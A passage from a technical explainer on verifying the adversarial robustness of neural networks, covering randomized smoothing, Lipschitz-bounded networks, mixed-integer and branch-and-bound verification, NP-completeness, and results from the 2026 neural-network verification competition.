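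The number of samples limits the certified radius even if every vote agrees. At σ = 0.5, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of 1.23 with 1,000 samples and 1.91 with 100,000. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify, so a large σ reduces accuracy at small radii.

For everyday predictions, 100 copies may be enough, but g then has to abstain when the vote is close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, g abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An adversary can force g to abstain by moving an image, still within the certified radius, to a point where the vote is nearly even.

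The guarantee is also specific to L2. A 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so changing each of them by one brightness step out of 255 is an L2 change of about 1.5. A certificate of radius 1 doesn't cover even that change, so it isn't comparable with the L∞ results above.

### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 19% at 2.0, using the best noise level for each radius. Later methods use a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove much of the noise from each copy before classifying it. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) compare this approach with their own, which uses a second smoothed model to choose the noise level for each image. That choice stays the same within some radius, and the certified radius is the smaller of that radius and the radius for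 the label.

| L2 radius on ImageNet | Denoiser, σ = 0.5 | Denoiser, σ = 1.0 | σ chosen for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.4% | 56.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 47.8% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 52.4% | 37.4% | 48.0% |
| 1.5 | 34.8% | 29.4% | 33.6% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 24.0% | 17.0% |

Sun and colleagues report gains of 8.6% to 17.1% at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but these are relative gains over an earlier method that also varies the noise. A fixed σ of 0.5 did slightly better than their method up to a radius of 1.5. The fixed-σ model's accuracy drops to zero at 2.0 because they used 10,000 samples, which limits its radius to about 1.6. Their method is therefore mainly useful when one model has to cover both small and large radii.

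Computing time is the main obstacle to using smoothing. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify ImageNet's 50,000 test images, with 100,000 samples each, at over 1,500 GPU-hours. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times as fast, by treating the network as linear near each input and calculating the effect of the noise.

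*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) saves more time by weakening the guarantee. It replaces the certificate, which takes 2,000 runs of the network in total, with a test that takes one run, plus 50 to choose the label. The test is tuned on sample images so that, on average, at most 5% of all future inputs both pass it and have a label that an adversary has changed. At an L2 radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, 56.11% of images passed, while ordinary smoothing certified 70.06%. Passing does not guarantee that a particular image is robust, so the test is not sound in the sense used for verifiers.

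Networks with a small Lipschitz constant can be certified with certainty and little computation. Multiplying the constants of the layers usually gives a bound on the network's constant that is much too large, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this in *LipNeXt* by using only operations that never increase L2 distances. The product is then 1, and the lead of the top score gives a safe radius after one run. Their largest model, with two billion parameters, has a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 41.2% at a radius of 0.14 and 22.4% at a radius of 1. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured 56.08% for ordinary smoothing at the smaller radius, and the denoiser with σ = 0.5 reached 52.4% at the larger one. Smoothing certifies many more images, but it needs thousands of runs for each and leaves a small chance of error.

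## Exhaustive search: settling every case

A digital image has finitely many neighbours, so in principle a tester could run the model on all of them and find the worst-case deviation. At an L∞ tolerance of 8/255, each colour value in a CIFAR-10 photograph can take up to 17 levels, from 8 steps darker to 8 steps brighter. With 3,072 colour values, there are up to 17³⁰⁷² possible images, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰. Even at a tolerance of 1/255, there are up to about 10¹⁴⁶⁶.

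Enumeration works only for small neighbourhoods. If the adversary may change just one of the 3,072 values, there are 783,361 possible images, and a computer that classifies 10,000 images a second can check them in 78 seconds. With two changed values the check takes almost a year, and with three about 250,000 years. For larger neighbourhoods, exhaustive search needs a way to rule out many inputs at once.

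### Grids

A Lipschitz constant lets a finite number of points cover a continuous neighbourhood. If the output changes by at most L times the input distance, and every permitted input lies within h of some tested point, then

D(ε) ≤ largest deviation at the tested points + Lh.

The small network from earlier, f(x) = ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3), has slope 0 or 4 everywhere, so L = 4. With the original input at 0 and ε = 1, nine evenly spaced points from −1 to 1 are 0.25 apart, so every input in that range is within 0.125 of one of them. The largest deviation at the nine points is 1, so the deviation anywhere in the range is at most 1 + 4 × 0.125 = 1.5, which proves that the network is robust for δ = 1.5.

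The strength of the proof depends on how tight the value for L is. Multiplying the constants of the two layers gives 8 instead of 4, and nine points then prove only a bound of 2. Getting back to 1.5 takes 17 points. The network with a narrow spike, which 1,000 random starts usually miss, has a constant of 20,000. A grid can't miss the spike if the tester knows this constant, but it needs 40,001 points to bring the error term Lh down to 0.5.

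Grids quickly become impractical as the number of inputs grows. With nine values per pixel, the grid for a 784-pixel digit has about 10⁷⁴⁸ points. The grid that Engstrom and colleagues used for rotations and translations was small enough to check, but they had no Lipschitz constant to bound how much the output could change between grid points, so their search could find failures but not rule them out.

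According to Dreossi and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2017) also reduced the neighbourhood to separate points but gave the search to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a list of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The solver can reject many points together by showing that they contradict the same condition. The method works for any activation function, not just ReLU. If the solver finds no misclassified point, the tester still needs an argument, such as one based on a Lipschitz constant, to cover the inputs between the points.

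### From points to cases

A ReLU unit is either on, in which case it passes its input through, or off, in which case it outputs 0. Once we fix which units are on, the whole network is a linear function. The inputs that produce this on/off pattern satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so a linear-programming solver can find the exact maximum among them. The small network has two units and therefore four patterns:

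| First unit | Second unit | Inputs | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0.5 to 0.75 | 4x − 2 | 1 |
| on | on | 0.75 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| off | on | none | – | – |

The worst-case deviation is therefore exactly 1. This method settles the spike network just as easily. Its three units have four possible patterns, and the solver finds the peak at x = −0.49995 however narrow the spike is.

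A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ patterns. Each of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, has 300 units and therefore up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Complete methods therefore try to settle most patterns without checking each one individually.

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It treats the input and output of each unit as separate variables and first looks for values that satisfy all the linear conditions, even if some outputs don't match their inputs. It then repairs the mismatched units one at a time. Only when a unit keeps becoming mismatched after repairs does it split the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off.

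Mixed-integer programming instead gives each unit a variable s that must be 0 or 1. If the unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output a must satisfy

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ us and a ≤ z − l(1 − s).

These conditions force a to be 0 when s = 0 and to equal z when s = 1. If we let s take any value between 0 and 1, they describe the triangle relaxation. A general-purpose solver can maximise the deviation over all the variables together. It keeps track of the largest deviation found so far and an upper bound on the deviation any solution could achieve, and stops when the two meet.

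Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, applied this encoding to a harder problem, in which the adversary changes the training data and the solver must also represent the training process. They point out that even if the solver runs out of time, any solution it has found is a working attack and any upper bound is a valid certificate. For a linear model trained on 100 examples, the solver could prove within an hour which attack was worst only when the adversary flipped fewer than six labels. On another small data set, tighter relaxations improved the upper bound faster but hardly helped to find attacks. Adding a dedicated attack search greatly shortened the time to a complete proof, because the proof requires the best attack found and the upper bound to converge.

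### Branch-and-bound

The leading verifiers combine attacks and relaxations in a procedure called branch-and-bound:

1. Compute an upper bound U on the deviation with a relaxation. If U ≤ δ, the model is robust.
2. Run the model on promising inputs, such as the one that maximises the relaxed problem. If its deviation exceeds δ, the model is not robust.
3. Otherwise, split the problem in two, either by fixing one unit as on or off or by cutting the input region, and repeat the procedure on each part.

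The model is robust if every part ends up with a bound of at most δ. Splitting on units must eventually give an answer, because the relaxation is exact once every unit is fixed. According to the description of the verifier PyRAT in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), PyRAT is complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it always reaches a true or false answer if it has enough time.

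On the small network, the triangle relaxation gave a bound of 1.75, too high to prove robustness for δ = 1.5. Splitting the first unit cuts the interval at x = 0.5. To the left, both units are off and the output is 0. To the right, the first unit outputs exactly 4x − 2, and the second outputs at least 0 and at least 4x − 3, so the network's output is at most

4x − 2 − max(0, 4x − 3),

which never exceeds 1. The bound is now exact, and the network is robust for δ = 1.5. For δ = 0.5, the relaxed problem reaches its maximum at x = 0.75, and running the network there gives a deviation of 1, which is a counterexample. The unsplit relaxation had its maximum at the same point, so a verifier that runs step 2 would find this counterexample before splitting anything.

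The number of splits needed depends on the relaxation. With interval propagation, cutting at 0.5 does not improve the overall bound, because the bound on the right-hand part is still 2. Interval propagation needs three pieces, with cuts at 0.75 and 0.875, to prove a bound of 1.5.

Cutting the input region works well for networks with few inputs, and splitting on units is usually better for images. A unit needs no split if its input is always positive or always negative in the neighbourhood, so the difficulty depends largely on how many units have inputs that could take either sign. With 20 such units, there may be over a million parts to check.

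### NP-completeness

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example in a ball is NP-complete. Checking a proposed example is quick, because it only requires running the network on it, but finding an example is at least as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

We can see why by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause in a list true, where each clause has three terms, such as "a or not b or c". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test networks that encode such puzzles. A network of this kind needs one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and two sorts of hidden unit:

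- For the clause "a or not b or c", the unit ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, as long as the inputs are 0 or 1. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
- For each variable x, the expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 if x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output adds these up, so it is 0 only if no variable has an intermediate value.

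The permitted inputs form an L∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point whose entries are all 0.5. At least one of them gives a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that settled every case quickly would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

The theorem concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't show that a particular network is hard to verify. The competition had 100 puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables and an average time limit of 100 seconds. A puzzle with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible answers, but four verifiers settled all 100 puzzles correctly.

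Unless every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, any sound verifier that is always fast must leave some robust inputs uncertified. Unlike a counterexample, a proof of robustness may be very long, because it may have to cover an enormous number of parts. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require a checkable proof for claims of robustness as well.

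### The 2026 competition

In VNN-COMP 2026, the organisers ran 13 verifiers on cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a set of permitted inputs, a property and a time limit, often around 100 seconds. Many properties concern robustness, but some concern a controller's stability or a prediction's accuracy. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. If two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample.

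The main track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. The table shows the four leading verifiers and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs PGD and then a relaxation, without splitting.

| Verifier | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Share solved | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% | 0 |
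| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% | 14 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so on these instances splitting into cases helped far more with proofs than with finding counterexamples. The gap in proofs may be larger than usual, because the designers of several benchmarks removed instances that a plain relaxation could prove. Vibecheck came second, and its developers had an AI coding tool, Claude Code, write it over two months.

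One benchmark of small sentence classifiers raised the winner's share from 90.9% to 93.8%. It supplied 1,080 of the instances, and the winner solved them all. The next table shows how the winner's success varied with the type of network.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% | 76.2% |
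| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 49.5% |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% | none |
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80.0% | 16.5% |
| Image classifier VGGNet16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% | none |

The number of parameters evidently doesn't predict well how hard a network is to verify. The winner solved every instance for the largest network, including some that let the adversary change only one pixel. It had the most trouble with the transformers, which are tiny but contain operations more complicated than ReLU, even though the tolerance was only 1/255. Verifiers have also improved. When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu properties, some took days and some never finished, but three verifiers have now settled all 186 within 116 seconds each. Even VGGNet16 is small compared with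 language models, though. Llama 3 70B, which was used to judge jailbreaks, has about 500 times as many parameters.

The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, while no other verifier reported more than 123. This result needs caution because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly every instance for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. A verifier that always answered "robust" would probably get a perfect score. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

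Unsolved cases can also leave comparisons between models undecided. Kaulen, who designed a benchmark of networks with certified training, ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 2/255. It certified 66.04% of the images for the standard network and 60.28% for a wider one, but ran out of time on 6.58% and 14.33%. True robust accuracy is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62% for the first and 60.28% and 74.61% for the second, so either could be more robust. The winner of the competition, which favoured hard images from such networks, solved 63.3% of the instances in this benchmark.

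### Numerical tolerance changes the problem

Computers round numbers, so the competition used to accept counterexamples that broke an instance's conditions by up to a small fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this can make a provably safe instance count as violated. One verifier could then prove the property while another produced a counterexample, and both answers would count as correct.

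For example, let ε = 0.6 and δ = 0.4 for the small network. The output at x = 0.6 is exactly 0.4, so the network is robust. If the checker accepts inputs up to 0.0001 outside the neighbourhood, someone can submit x = 0.6001, where the output is 0.4004, and the network fails. The proof for ε = 0.6 is still correct, but the checker has changed the problem by raising ε to 0.6001. A tester who wants such a margin should include it in ε from the start, so that the verifier and the checker use the same neighbourhood.

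Since 2026, a submitted input has had to satisfy the original conditions exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output also meets the conditions exactly, the counterexample is valid and overrules any claim of robustness. If the output misses them by at most 0.0001, the verifier that submitted the input still gets full points, but its answer can't be used to penalise another verifier that claimed to have proved robustness. In the example, x = 0.6 would be such a case.

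Contradictory answers very close to the boundary can therefore still both earn points. Ladner and colleagues accept this compromise because the reference software also rounds, so its result may differ from exact arithmetic. Using the same software every time makes the verdict repeatable, but another program might give a different one. Rounding also affects proofs. PyRAT's developers promise soundness despite rounding when the tool runs on an ordinary processor, but it also uses graphics processors for large networks.

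### Exact search against heuristic search

Comparisons between tools show how much a heuristic search can miss. The competition benchmark SoundnessBench contains networks with counterexamples deliberately made hard for methods such as PGD to find. SuperSimple, which relies on PGD, found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 45 of the 60 instances and Vibecheck for 39. The team behind α,β-CROWN designed the benchmark, which may have helped it, but Vibecheck, which came from outside that team, also succeeded on most instances. Because these networks are artificial, the results don't show how often attacks fail on other networks.

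In *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026), Si and Zhang compared three searches on systems that infer a program from a few examples, as a spreadsheet does when it fills in a column. The adversary changes the outputs of some examples to make the system infer the wrong program. Like poisoning, this attacks the data the system learns from, but the search problem is similar. The table gives the share of 30 tasks on which each search succeeded with two edits. The margin is the number of examples on which the intended program and a rival disagree.

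| Margin | Combinations to check | Exact search | Greedy search | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 153 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 210 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Greedy search picks the most damaging single edit, then the most damaging second one. With a margin of 3, changing one output to match the rival leaves the intended program with one mismatch and the rival with two, so the system still infers the intended program. After a second such edit, the intended program has two mismatches and the rival has one, so the system switches to the rival. The first edit does no visible damage, so greedy search has no basis for choosing it. The flat region around 0 in the small network misleads a gradient search in the same way.

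Beam search, which kept the 32 best partial attacks instead of one, matched exact search every time, so greedy search had failed because it looked only one step ahead. Confirming that beam search had missed nothing still required the exact result. Exact search was also limited here, because Si and Zhang considered only a fixed list of replacement outputs. For the margin of 2, the list had three replacements for each of six examples. A replacement outside the list might succeed where these fail.

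Tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, allow the same comparison on ordinary data. A mixed-integer program can represent an ensemble exactly, with one 0-or-1 variable for each threshold in the trees. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) noticed that adversarial examples for one ensemble tend to change the same few features. They therefore tried a search that could change only those features, about 19% of the total on average.

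Any adversarial example the restricted search finds is valid for the full ensemble, because the unchanged features keep their real values. But when the search finds none, one may still exist that changes other features. This happened for 6.4% of the examples on average and for 11.8% in the worst experiment. A tester who treated a failed search as proof of robustness would overestimate robust accuracy by the same number of percentage points.

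Cascioli and colleagues avoid the mistake by running the full search whenever the restricted one finds nothing. For one type of ensemble trained on handwritten digits, the full search took 20 minutes to process 10,000 examples. The restricted search was 6.3 times as fast. The combined search was 5.5 times as fast and found every adversarial example the full search could find. But for random forests, another type of ensemble, the full search reached a six-hour limit on six of the ten data sets before processing all the examples.

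### What each method proves

An exhaustive search succeeds if it reaches an answer, whether or not the model is robust. The table assumes that each program handles rounding correctly.

| Method | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The model is not robust. Anyone can check the input it found, and D(ε) is at least that input's deviation. | The model may be robust, or the attack may have missed a failure. The largest deviation found is still a lower bound on D(ε). |
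| Relaxation | The model is robust, because D(ε) ≤ U ≤ δ. | The model may be robust or not, because U may be too high. D(ε) is still at most U. |
| Exhaustive search | The model is robust, or there is a counterexample. If the search runs until its two bounds meet, it gives D(ε) exactly. | The search ran out of time or memory. D(ε) lies between the largest deviation found and the highest bound on any remaining part. |
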